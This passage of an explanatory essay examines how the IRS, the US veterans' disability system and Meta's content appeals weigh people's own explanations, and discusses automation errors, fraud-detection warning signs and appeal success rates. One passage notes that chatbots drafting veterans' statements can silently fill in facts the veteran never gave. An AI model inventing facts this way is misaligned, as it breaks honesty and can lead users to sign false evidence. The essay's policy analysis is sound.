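In tax year 2010, about 250,000 taxpayers with late-filing penalties and 1.2 million with late-payment penalties qualified for the waiver but didn't get it, according to *Penalty Abatement Procedures Should Be Applied Consistently to All Taxpayers* (2012), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The penalties came to more than $181 million. The Tax Adviser reported from the audit that more than 90% of the individuals who qualified didn't receive the waiver. TIGTA noted that the IRS granted it only on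 request and did little to publicise it.

TIGTA also criticized the IRS for granting the waiver to people who hadn't yet paid their current tax, which made it less useful for encouraging payment. Some taxpayers who had reasonable cause were getting the waiver instead of reasonable-cause relief, which could hurt them later. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations and planned to review the order in which it considered the two kinds of relief.

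The audit is also usually cited as the source of the claim that the Reasonable Cause Assistant was wrong 89% of the time. According to Buttonow's article, TIGTA found that 89% of a sample of abatements decided with the program were incorrect, and that employees corrected none of the errors. TIGTA's own summary of the audit doesn't include this figure. It says only that requests "were not always processed accurately" and that the IRS took immediate corrective action.

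The article doesn't give the size of the sample or explain how TIGTA chose it. It also describes the sample as "abatements", which normally means penalties the IRS has removed. If TIGTA used the word that way, the errors were in decisions to grant relief, but the article uses the figure to argue that the program led employees to deny relief to people who qualified. The article also cites a 2011 report by the IRS Advisory Council for a different figure, that the program gave the wrong answer to 55% of all abatement requests.

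These figures suggest that the program had serious problems, and it is especially worrying that employees corrected none of the errors in the sample. But neither figure is a good estimate of how often the program makes mistakes now. After the audit, the IRS agreed to modify the program and train employees to use it. In 2017 it changed the software to check the records of two or more people in most cases, which matters for couples who file jointly. According to a statement published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS has also been revising the reasonable cause categories with help from focus groups from its 2024 tax forums.

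### Relief without a request

In July 2026, the IRS (2026) announced that it would replace the first-time waiver with an Automatic Exemption from Penalty. When a computer processes a late return, it will check whether the taxpayer filed and paid on time in the three previous years, or in the previous 12 quarters for quarterly returns. If so, the IRS won't charge the penalty for late filing, late payment or late deposit, even if the taxpayer writes nothing, and will send a notice explaining why.

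The change starts with returns for tax year 2025 and quarterly returns for 2026. The exemption will fully replace the waiver for eligible returns due from January 2027. Until then, according to the IRS fact sheet *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026), taxpayers must still request the waiver for eligible 2024 returns and for eligible 2025 returns that the IRS processed before the new system started.

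The automatic exemption should reach far more people than waivers on request did. Nearly 220,000 taxpayers received the waiver on request in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (2026), a Taxpayer Advocate Service blog post by the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins. Her office estimates that the automatic rule would have given relief to over 1.5 million that year, about seven times as many. The estimate applies the new rule to past returns, so the real number may differ once people know about the rule.

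Collins told a conference in late 2025 that about a million people a year qualified for the waiver but didn't receive it, and that the overwhelming majority of them had lower incomes (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS to Provide Automatic Penalty Relief Next Filing Season*, 2025). The old system favored people who knew what to ask for, could get through on the phone or could pay an adviser.

The rule also removes most opportunities for presentation, because a taxpayer can't improve three years of filing dates by describing them well. The main way to qualify is to file and pay on time, which is what the IRS wants people to do and is, in strategic classification terms, a real improvement.

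The automatic exemption may still change behaviour for the worse. Someone with a clean record can now expect one late return to cost only interest. The exemption applies even if the taxpayer hasn't paid the tax in full, although TIGTA recommended in 2012 that the IRS make the waiver conditional on payment. Buttonow had worried that with automatic relief, taxpayers would no longer have to ask for forgiveness and hear what will happen next time. The new notices may provide some of that warning, but it is too early to know whether people will start filing later.

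Collins welcomes the exemption but objects that the IRS may apply it before considering whether a taxpayer had reasonable cause. Congress provided for reasonable cause relief in law, whereas the exemption is an IRS policy.

Suppose the designer had a clean record when she went into hospital. The IRS would apply the exemption automatically, and she would owe no penalty. Two years later, she forgets to file on time. Forgetfulness generally isn't reasonable cause, and she has already used the exemption, so she pays the penalty. If the IRS had excused the first late return because of her hospital stay, the exemption would have been available for the second.

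According to Collins, the IRS had agreed in writing to an approach that would have avoided this, and then changed course. She acknowledges the agency's concern that considering reasonable cause takes staff time. She proposes letting taxpayers replace the exemption with reasonable cause when the facts support it. This seems like a good compromise, because the IRS would only need to examine explanations from taxpayers who chose to send them. It would also give the designer a reason to submit the hospital's letter while it is easy to obtain.

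The dispute reflects a limit of the IRS's records, which show whether someone filed on time over the last three years but not why this year's return was late. People without a clean record still have to explain that themselves, and their requests for reasonable cause will depend on what they write and how an employee interprets it.

An agency's own records can also be wrong. In a case Olson describes, the program denied a taxpayer the first-time waiver because of penalties from two years earlier. Those penalties belonged to someone else who had filed under the taxpayer's Social Security number, so the taxpayer needed a person who would look beyond the record.

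### Misreporting when someone else supplies the figures

Tax returns show more directly how much an independent record helps. Employers report wages to the tax authority, and banks report interest, so a taxpayer who leaves out either will probably get caught. When private customers pay in cash, the authority often has only the taxpayer's word.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied this difference in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Taxpayers understated their income by well under 1% where a third party had reported it, and by around 40% where the authority relied on their own report.

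Most Danish income falls into the first group, so overall evasion was modest. For example, a person with 95 in wages and 5 in freelance income who hides 40% of the freelance income still reports 98 out of 100. The difference in evasion between the two types of income suggests that many Danes had little opportunity to cheat, so the low overall rate isn't strong evidence that they are unusually honest.

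The following year, the researchers sent letters warning of a possible audit to randomly selected people. The letters increased self-reported income but had no detectable effect on income that third parties reported. Audits the year before had the same pattern of effects. This makes sense if people already expected the tax authority to notice a missing salary, since the threat of an audit would add little.

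The experiment randomly assigned audits and letters but not third-party reporting. Wages differ from freelance earnings in other ways, such as how complicated they are to calculate, so some of the gap might exist even if a third party reported everything. The figures also include only what auditors found. If an employer paid part of a salary in cash and neither side disclosed it, the official report would look accurate and the audit might miss the cash.

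American figures follow the same pattern. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. In 2024, the IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. Its projections also group individual income by how much information the IRS gets about it from third parties.

| Information from third parties | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer also withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
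| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or none | Sole traders' profits, rent | 55% |

The percentages give the net amount misreported as a share of the amount that people should have reported. They include honest mistakes as well as evasion, and a sole trader has many more chances to make a mistake than an employee with one wage statement. The 2022 figures are projections from audits of older returns, so they can't show whether people's behaviour has changed since. The IRS adds an estimate of the income its auditors failed to find, whereas the Danish study counted only what auditors detected, so the 55% and the 40% aren't directly comparable.

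Sending the IRS a report on every sole trader would therefore not necessarily cut misreporting from 55% to 1%. A sole trader pays tax on profit, which is income minus expenses. Suppose a builder earns $80,000 and has $30,000 of expenses, leaving a profit of $50,000. If customers report all their payments to the IRS, the builder can no longer hide $20,000 of income by claiming to have earned only $60,000. But the builder could still reduce the reported profit by the same amount, to $30,000, by claiming $50,000 of expenses. To prevent this, the IRS would need independent records of the expenses too.

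## Disability claims by US veterans

Third-party reports of the kind that keep wage earners honest can verify only part of a disability claim, because no employer or bank records how much a knee hurts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which decides these claims for veterans, paid more than $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to Congress. Each veteran's payment depends on a rating from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, which reflects how much injuries and illnesses like theirs reduce earning power on average.

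### From statement to rating

A veteran files a claim, often with a written statement about the symptoms and how they began. The VA must make reasonable efforts to help collect the evidence, so its staff gather records and, where necessary, order a free medical examination. The examiner fills in a Disability Benefits Questionnaire, a form for one kind of disability or one body part. An employee called a rater weighs the evidence and sets the rating. The VA sends the veteran a decision letter, and the veteran can appeal.

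Gathering the evidence, making sense of it and sending out a decision used to take up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, according to Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the VA. He told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that the judgment itself was one of the quickest steps.

A tool called Automated Decision Support speeds up evidence gathering. It searches the veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. The VA first tried it in December 2021 on claims for higher ratings for high blood pressure. By 2026, the VA was using it for more than 170 diagnostic codes, which identify medical conditions.

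Slides published by SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, list the requirements a claim must meet to go through the tool. For example, the veteran's service treatment records must be in the file, and the VA must not have denied a claim for the same condition before. The claim's wording must also allow automated processing, so a claim containing the word "tort" goes to an employee instead. Wording can therefore affect whether the tool processes a claim, though nothing in the slides suggests that veterans receive more money by one route than the other.

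Raters still make the decision, and the tool doesn't suggest a rating. The VA had planned software to suggest ratings, called Smart Ratings Recommendation, but told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely. The raters' role could still change. According to Thomas, the VA has said that generative AI will be able to automate "preliminary adjudication". Government Executive (2026) reports that the VA's 2027 budget proposal includes $47.8 million for "Decision Intelligence and Automation".

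### Errors in the summary sheets

*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined the early version of the support tool used by the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the VA that decides claims. The inspectors checked 30 of the 97 blood pressure claims that staff completed with the tool between December 2021 and May 2022, and 30 of the 86 completed in the next four months. The summary sheets were deficient in 37% of the first sample and 57% of the second, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), a news report on the review. The samples are too small to tell whether the tool was getting worse.

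Some sheets left out blood pressure readings or medications, and some contained wrong readings. Others didn't mention that a reading came from an emergency room visit, when a patient's blood pressure may be unusually high. These faults can change the rating because it depends on the predominant reading. For example, a veteran might have seven readings high enough for a higher rating and five that are too low. If the sheet omits four of the high ones, the low readings outnumber the high ones five to three.

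The inspectors also judged 16 of the 60 decisions to be wrong, eight in each sample. They mainly blamed the instructions that project staff had received about which readings count as predominant and when a veteran needs a new examination. Those instructions differed from the VA's manual. The news report assumes that bad sheets caused the wrong decisions, but raters had a duty to check all the evidence themselves, whatever the sheet contained.

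The VA's own quality reviewers had checked some of the same sheets and reported 100% accuracy. A contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it reviewed. A missing reading leaves no gap on the page, so a reviewer has to check the clinic's records to find it.

*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported in November that VA employees blamed an automated tool for mistakes that can delay benefits or cause them to be denied. The VA has improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse. Some users are still unhappy with it. Jason Anderson, a rater who left the VA in May 2025, called the tool "really hit or miss" and said he often had to find what it had missed.

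Staff complaints don't show how often software causes a wrong rating, and the VA's overall accuracy figures don't isolate the software's effect. In spring 2026, raters decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%. The figure was close to 97% in early 2022, but the VA has also since hired thousands of claims staff who needed training.

### Survivors' claims that software decides alone

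The VA lets software grant some claims from the families of deceased veterans on its own. A surviving spouse, child or parent may qualify for a monthly payment if an injury or illness from military service caused the veteran's death. The VA began automating these claims in May 2020. The software reads the application and the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If the rules allow, it grants the claim, sets up the payment and writes the letter. It can't deny a claim, and any it can't grant goes to an employee.

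VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of the estimated 8,100 grants that the software made between September 2023 and August 2024. In most cases, the evidence supported the payment. But at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, and at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. These are cautious lower limits. The central estimates for improper payments are about 5% of decisions and $6.7 million, but they are very uncertain because they depend on only nine cases in the sample.

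In some of the nine cases, the survivor received too little money. In others, the software granted a claim without medical evidence connecting the death to military service, or without verifying the claimant's eligibility. The inspectors blamed defects in the automation, not survivors gaming it.

Most of the other defects were in how the VA explained its decisions. Rating decisions usually listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the software might have relied on other documents. Letters often referred survivors to a generic attachment instead of listing the facts the VA had accepted in their favour. An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but the VA closed the report that month without acting. In its reply to the inspectors, the VA maintained that the decisions comply with all legal requirements, but it agreed to improve the letters by October 2026.

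A decision letter is one of the few places where a claimant can learn what evidence the VA counted. A survivor who can't see which documents the software used can't tell if it missed one. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, a membership organisation, told the military news site Task & Purpose that he still supports automation for rules-based claims but wants human oversight strong enough to spot errors.

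### Statements written with a chatbot

Some veterans now use AI to prepare their claims. The War Horse describes an 80-year-old Marine Corps veteran and former software developer, whom it calls Chip. He told ChatGPT his symptoms from post-traumatic stress and from a cancer related to Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. He had it write the narrative for a supplemental claim, which asks the VA to review an earlier decision, and proofread the result several times. A month and a half later, the VA gave him a 100% rating, which added $2,000 to his monthly payment.

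Chip's success doesn't show that the wording helped, because the VA might have approved the claim even if he had written the statement himself. The VA presumes that military service caused certain diseases related to Agent Orange, so his medical and service records may have been enough. The quick decision is also weak evidence, because the average wait had already fallen from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three. Automated Decision Support may not even have processed the claim, since it excludes conditions that the VA has previously denied. A reporter is also probably more likely to hear about a chatbot-written claim that succeeded than about one that failed.

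A researcher could measure the effect by giving raters the same medical file with either the veteran's own statement or a chatbot's version of it. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

A chatbot can improve a statement, pad it or make it false. For example, the VA rates migraine largely by how often attacks force a person to stop what they are doing, but a veteran might write only "I get bad headaches and miss work." A chatbot could improve the statement by asking how often this happens. He might then check his calendar and add that twice a month he spends most of a day lying in a dark room.

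If the chatbot instead adds that the headaches "profoundly affect every aspect of daily life", the statement gets longer but gives the rater no new information. And if it writes "four times a month" when the veteran never gave a number, he submits fabricated evidence when he signs the statement, even if he didn't notice the change. This could easily happen because language models often fill in missing facts without saying so, as they did in the legal experiment described earlier. Careful proofreading like Chip's is a good safeguard, but a veteran who doesn't know why the number matters might miss the error.

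### Paid companies and outside examiners

Veterans can get free help with disability claims from the VA and from accredited advisers at veterans' organisations and in state and county governments. Many pay a company anyway. Federal law bars companies from charging for help with a first claim, but Congress removed the criminal penalties in 2006. Air Force Times' *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings* (2026) reports that the number of companies has grown enormously since then. Over ten years, the VA sent letters to at least 40 companies telling them to stop.

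Some of these companies may provide a legitimate service. An adviser who tells a veteran to request an old hospital record is supplying a missing fact, whether or not the law allows the fee. Arranging for a doctor to sign a form with ready-made findings is quite different. David Pineda, who runs a claims company, told Air Force Times that some organisations are "DBQ mills", referring to the Disability Benefits Questionnaire.

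Such a business is possible because veterans can download the questionnaire and take it to a doctor outside the VA. The VA vets and trains its own examiners but not these outside doctors. It stopped publishing the questionnaires in April 2020, and said this was partly because it had become better able to examine veterans itself and guard against fraud. Congress then made it publish them again.

In 2022 the inspector general recommended that the VA clarify how staff should verify the signatures and credentials on outside forms. The VA responded by weakening the check. Staff previously had to authenticate this information, but the revised manual told them only to consider its authenticity, and generally to take the forms at face value. For example, a rater must still see a medical licence number on the form, but doesn't have to check whether it belongs to the person who signed.

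VA OIG's *Without Effective Controls, Public Disability Benefits Questionnaires* (2024) examined a sample of 100 claims from 2022, which included 207 outside questionnaires. From the sample, the inspectors estimated that veterans had submitted about 66,000 such forms with 31,900 claims, and that the VA had accepted and used 97% of the forms.

A high acceptance rate would be fine if nearly all the forms were sound. The VA had no list of warning signs, so the inspectors settled on six to look for when judging the risk of unsound forms.

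| Warning sign | Estimated claims | Share of the 31,900 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details that don't match | 15,000 | 47% |
| Other evidence contradicts the form | 13,700 | 43% |
| Signs of alteration, such as mixed typefaces | 10,800 | 34% |
| Examiner more than 100 miles away, for an examination in person | 6,100 | 19% |
| Veteran refused to attend a VA examination | 5,100 | 16% |
| 100% rating without evidence of current treatment confirming the severity | 3,200 | 10% |

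An estimated 69% of claims had at least one sign, 55% had at least two and 24% had at least three. The VA awarded about $390 million in claims that relied mainly on a form with at least one sign. The inspectors didn't determine that any of these payments were improper, so neither the 69% nor the $390 million measures fraud.

Some of the signs are much stronger evidence than others. A mismatched address may only mean that a doctor has moved. Contradictory medical evidence is more worrying, especially when it comes from a routine appointment unrelated to the claim.

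One case in the sample had several signs. In January 2022, a veteran submitted a form showing that he had lost a lot of movement in both knees. The form mixed typefaces and gave an address in Austin, Texas, for the examiner, while a national registry listed the examiner in Galveston, more than 200 miles away. The veteran's limbs had moved normally at a physical examination two months earlier, and he refused to attend a new examination at the VA. The VA nevertheless raised his rating from 10% to 40% for each knee, which helped him get a permanent 100% rating overall.

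The VA had a process for checking outside forms after it decided claims. One employee did about 1,080 reviews a year. When a form looked suspicious, she asked the doctor who had signed it four questions, such as whether they had examined the veteran in person. About half of the doctors didn't reply, and if a follow-up also failed, the VA closed the review. She had referred only ten forms for further action since 2017. The process was also badly suited to catching dishonest doctors, because it relied on their own answers.

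The VA agreed to all the inspectors' recommendations. These included training staff to recognise suspect forms, making examiners sign under penalty of perjury, and asking them to name any organisation that had requested the examination.

### The fraud-detection tool

The inspectors also urged the VA to keep developing a system for analysing outside questionnaires. In February 2026, VA official James Smith told a House subcommittee that such a tool would be ready that year. It would use Power BI, a Microsoft data analysis program, and be able to analyse just over a million forms going back to 2010, according to Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on 'telltale signs' of fraud*.

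Smith described two "telltale signs": missing information in the signature block and an examiner more than 100 miles from the veteran's home. MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Drops 10-Year AI Claims Review Plan After Veteran Backlash* lists repetitive or templated phrasing across different veterans' forms as a third.

*AI, the VA, and Fraud*, from the Military Officers Association of America (MOAA), recounts an early news report of a plan to use AI to flag problems in claims dating back to 2010. Many veterans feared that the VA would reopen their cases. Clayton Simms, a Marine Corps veteran who runs a YouTube channel on veterans' issues, said they took the news to mean "they're coming after me", whether or not they had committed fraud. DAV, the organisation Hope works for, asked the VA how it had developed and tested the tool, and how it would validate it before using it on veterans' files.

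In March the VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that the department would use old forms only to learn the patterns of fraud, which it would then look for in new claims, and that it would not reopen or reprocess old claims. This may have been more of a clarification than a retreat, as the MyMilitaryBenefits headline presents it, because Smith had already told Congress that the old forms would supply the patterns needed to identify future problems, according to Air Force Times.

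The VA had not deployed the tool by 16 June 2026, when it replied to Small Wars Journal's *The VA and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critical essay by a disabled veteran. The VA said the tool was still in development and would be used only on future claims. It also said this was "not an AI tool" because it relied on manual data entry and analysis. The VA doesn't appear to have announced a launch since then.

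The same statement promised that the VA would not reduce or deny any veteran's claim because of the effort, which is hard to take literally. A flag could lead to a new medical examination, according to MyBaseGuide's *VA's Review of Over 1 Million Disability Claims Sparks Concern*. If the new examiner finds that a knee moves normally, the veteran will probably get less than they would have based on the original form. The VA may mean that a flag won't decide a claim by itself, which would be sensible.

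Some veterans' advocates want stronger protection than a promise. A Senate bill, the Fraud in VA Disability Exams Act, would stop the VA from changing a final rating without a criminal conviction, according to a lawyer quoted in CCK Law's *VA's DBQ Fraud Tool*. VA officials object that waiting for a conviction takes too long. As the lawyer describes it, the bill would protect existing ratings but not new claims, which are what the VA now says the tool will check.

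### Similar wording in honest and fraudulent claims

There is a reasonable case for looking at repeated phrases. In 57 of the 207 questionnaires, the inspectors found that different examiners in different states had used identical or nearly identical language. They didn't count this among their six warning signs, but they thought it could mean that someone other than the examiner had written part of the form. A rater who sees one claim at a time would be unlikely to notice the repetition. Andrew Tangen, president of an association of county officers who help veterans with claims, supports automated screening and thinks it might reveal how common the problem is.

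But shared wording is evidence of a shared source, which may be honest. Doctors have stock phrases, and advisers reuse paragraphs that explain a condition clearly. Two veterans who ask the same chatbot for help may get similar sentences about symptoms they really have. The VA could also add to the repetition. According to The War Horse, a member of Congress said in April that the department had since August 2025 been testing an AI program that fills in these questionnaires from medical records.

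Distance can be misleading too. The inspectors counted a distant examiner only when the examination was supposed to have taken place in person, but press descriptions of the new tool don't mention this limit. Tangen gives the example of a veteran in St Paul, Minnesota, who is treated for post-traumatic stress by video from San Antonio, Texas. Rural veterans may also travel a long way to see a specialist. The Social Security Administration, which runs other disability programmes, uses this warning sign more carefully. According to VA OIG, its staff look for distant doctors where there is no apparent logical reason for the distance.

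The VA doesn't appear to have published a false-alarm rate for the tool, and even a fairly low one could affect many people. If 200 of 10,000 new forms contained invented findings, for example, a tool that flagged 80% of those and 10% of the honest forms would flag 160 bad forms and 980 honest ones. About six in seven flags would fall on honest veterans.

How much a flagged form would hurt an honest veteran depends on what staff do next. If they order a free VA examination, the veteran has to wait longer and attend another appointment, but the rater gets evidence from an examiner whom neither the veteran nor a claims company picked. If the rater instead gives the flagged form less weight, the veteran could lose money because a doctor used a common phrase.

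Comparing the facts in the forms would probably work better than comparing the prose. Two doctors might both write "pain on prolonged standing" because it is a natural way to describe a bad knee. It would be much stranger if both forms also gave the same range of movement for each knee, number of flare-ups a month and date of the original injury. The suspicious poverty records in Colombia matched in this way.

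Publicity about the warning signs will also help the people the VA most wants to catch. A company that knows about the phrase check can have a language model reword every form at almost no cost. It can also complete each signature block and find examiners closer to its clients. Honest doctors who reuse a paragraph have no reason to make these changes. If enough companies adapt, most of the forms flagged for repeated wording could come from honest doctors.

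A company would find it much harder to change what other doctors have already written. For the veteran with the bad knees, rewording the form and correcting the examiner's address would have removed two of the warning signs, but the rater could still have found the normal result from his physical examination two months earlier.

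## Appeals against content moderation decisions

A moderator deciding an appeal about a social media post already has the main evidence, because the post is on file and usually nobody disputes what it contains. The dispute is often about what the author meant. No outside institution keeps a record of that, whereas a VA rater who doubts a doctor's form can look for another doctor's findings on the same condition.

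Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed a user's meme about the Armenian genocide as hate speech. The meme showed a cartoon character with a Turkish flag for a face, looking at two buttons. One was labelled with the claim that the genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians had deserved it. Taken literally, the meme both denies the genocide and defends it, but it makes more sense as mockery of people who do both.

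The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, overturned the removal. Most of its members thought the user was condemning hatred or raising awareness of it, which Meta's rules allow. In 2021 the Board recommended that Meta let people claim such an exception when they appeal, and Meta agreed, according to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025).

### How an appeal to Meta works

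Since 2022, Meta has told people which policy they broke when it removes their posts for hate speech, bullying or links to dangerous organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024). Meta (2026) is also introducing an AI assistant worldwide that users can ask why a post was removed and how to appeal.

A removal may also add a strike to the user's account. Strikes expire after a year, but a user who collects enough can lose the account. Since the start of 2025, people who break a less severe rule for the first time have been able to either appeal or avoid the strike by completing an educational exercise. Nearly three million people started the exercise within three months, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

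Meta lets users who appeal a removal add context, whichever policy the removal was based on. It introduced this option on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. A user can, for example, choose "it was a joke" as an explanation.

It is getting harder to tell whether a person or software considers the explanation given in an appeal. Meta has long used both software and people for first decisions, while people have usually handled appeals, according to a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). But Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision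 when someone appeals against losing an account, but it doesn't promise this for appeals about single posts.

Some users doubt that people decide even the account appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't ask for another review. Constantin calls the appeal automated, but the refusal could also have come from a hurried employee. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

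A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the accounts in question. But Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Both accounts could be true, because Meta's 13% is an average. A system could make far fewer mistakes about scams but more about satire. The Oversight Board's co-chairs also think AI systems struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). A user's explanation matters most in these cases.

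If Meta reviews a removal and upholds it, the user can appeal to the Oversight Board, which has accepted user appeals since October 2020 (Facebook, 2021). The Board received 558,235 cases in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 submissions. It cannot take appeals from users who have lost their accounts. Its first case about a disabled account, in June 2026, came from Meta.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's ban but criticised how the company treats people who lose their accounts. Many of the more than 750 public comments on the case came from people who said that they couldn't appeal, or that software seemed to have rejected their appeal. The Board wants platforms to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

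### Appeal rights in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users stronger rights. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally give the user a statement of reasons that explains the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule involved, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the result.

In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to European Commission figures reported by Stieffatre for Agence Europe. Like published benefit criteria, a statement of reasons for such a decision helps both honest and dishonest users, because they learn from it which rule to address and which exception to claim.

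The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20 of the Act requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means.

This protection may be weaker than it sounds. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, argues that the wording seems to let staff supervise the system at a high level without examining every complaint. Under that interpretation, a user's explanation could be processed by a model and never read by a person. A stricter interpretation would require a person to review every complaint, which could require an enormous amount of staff time from platforms.

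To stop people from flooding the system, Article 23 of the Act also requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider the number of such complaints, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

These rules might deter someone who files hundreds of baseless complaints, but they will do little about a user who falsely claims that a post was a joke. The user has complained only once, and a reviewer who can't tell whether the claim is true can hardly call it manifestly unfounded.

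A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It asks the platform for the post and may decide in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

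Hanson ran her business from Portugal, so in principle she could have used this route, but it probably would not have given her a real review. In the year to March 2026, Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Most of the other users can expect a default decision in their favour, which Meta is free to ignore.

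### Claims that a post was a joke

In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules, according to the Oversight Board. Eight in ten of these users added context. Of those, one in three chose "it was a joke" and one in five chose "to raise awareness".

(Meta counts more than 7.3 million appeals that month and describes the option as available under any policy, so the Board's total may include some appeals that weren't about hate speech.)

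These numbers show that people want to explain themselves, but they don't measure how many of the explanations were true or how often each one succeeded.

Some posts can't be judged correctly without the poster's explanation. Suppose two people share the same racist cartoon without a caption. One is an anti-racism campaigner who wants her followers to see what is circulating in their town, and the other agrees with the cartoon. Meta's rules allow the first post and forbid the second. A moderator who sees only the cartoon has to treat both posts the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

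If the campaigner explains her purpose, the moderator can reach the right decision. But the other user can give the same explanation just as easily, and neither can prove it.

A claim that anyone can make without effort or risk can still be informative if honest people make it more often than dishonest people do. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 appeals concern real satire, and that 180 of those 200 users choose the explanation "it was a joke", along with 400 of the other 800. Then 31% of the posts with that explanation are satire, compared with 5% of the rest. If users learn that this explanation often succeeds, and 720 of the other 800 choose it too, the share of satire among posts with that explanation falls to 20%, which is what the moderator would have assumed without any explanation.

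An honest answer can also be irrelevant. Meta makes an exception for satire, but someone who posts a slur because they find it funny can truthfully say they were joking without qualifying for it. The 1.9 million people who chose this answer were therefore not all lying, but the automated system had not misjudged all of their posts either.

A moderator can check a stated purpose against posts and replies from before the removal. The campaigner may have posted about racism for years, or her followers' replies may show that they understood her. Her own earlier posts aren't an independent record, but she had less reason to write them with a moderator in mind.

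A user who expects moderators to object could add "sharing this to condemn it" to the original post. The words are still better evidence there than in an appeal, because followers will see them. Someone who wants to spread a racist cartoon among people who like it may not want to tell them that he condemns it, but only the reviewer will read his appeal.

### How often appeals succeed

Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Reviewers outside the platforms reversed a larger share in most categories.

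| Reviewer and period | What they reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms in the EU, first two years of the Act | 165 million contested decisions | About 30% |
| EU outside bodies, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 removed posts | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, same period | More than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up | 63% |
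| Appeals Centre Europe, same period | Fewer than 150 suspended accounts | 35% |
| Oversight Board, 2023 | 53 cases | Around 90% |

The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Most of those cases came from people who wanted a platform to take something down. For people trying to get a post back, the rate was 52%. It also varied by rule, and the Centre reversed 65% of removals for restricted goods and services but 43% of those for harassment and bullying.

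The headline figure also excludes the 7,378 default decisions, which made up 72% of the total. Counting them as wins would raise users' success rate to 88%. But nobody at the Centre had seen the content in those cases, so users' explanations could not have affected the outcome.

Winning an appeal doesn't always change what the platform does. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, but it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

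The Oversight Board's 90% figure is the least useful guide to an ordinary user's chances, because the Board chooses a few dozen cases from hundreds of thousands. Its figures also include summary decisions, which it introduced in 2023 for cases where Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board shortlisted them.

### Why a reversal doesn't show that the wording worked

A platform could reach the same 30% without anyone reading the appeals, so the figure doesn't show that tens of millions of people got a better result because of their arguments.

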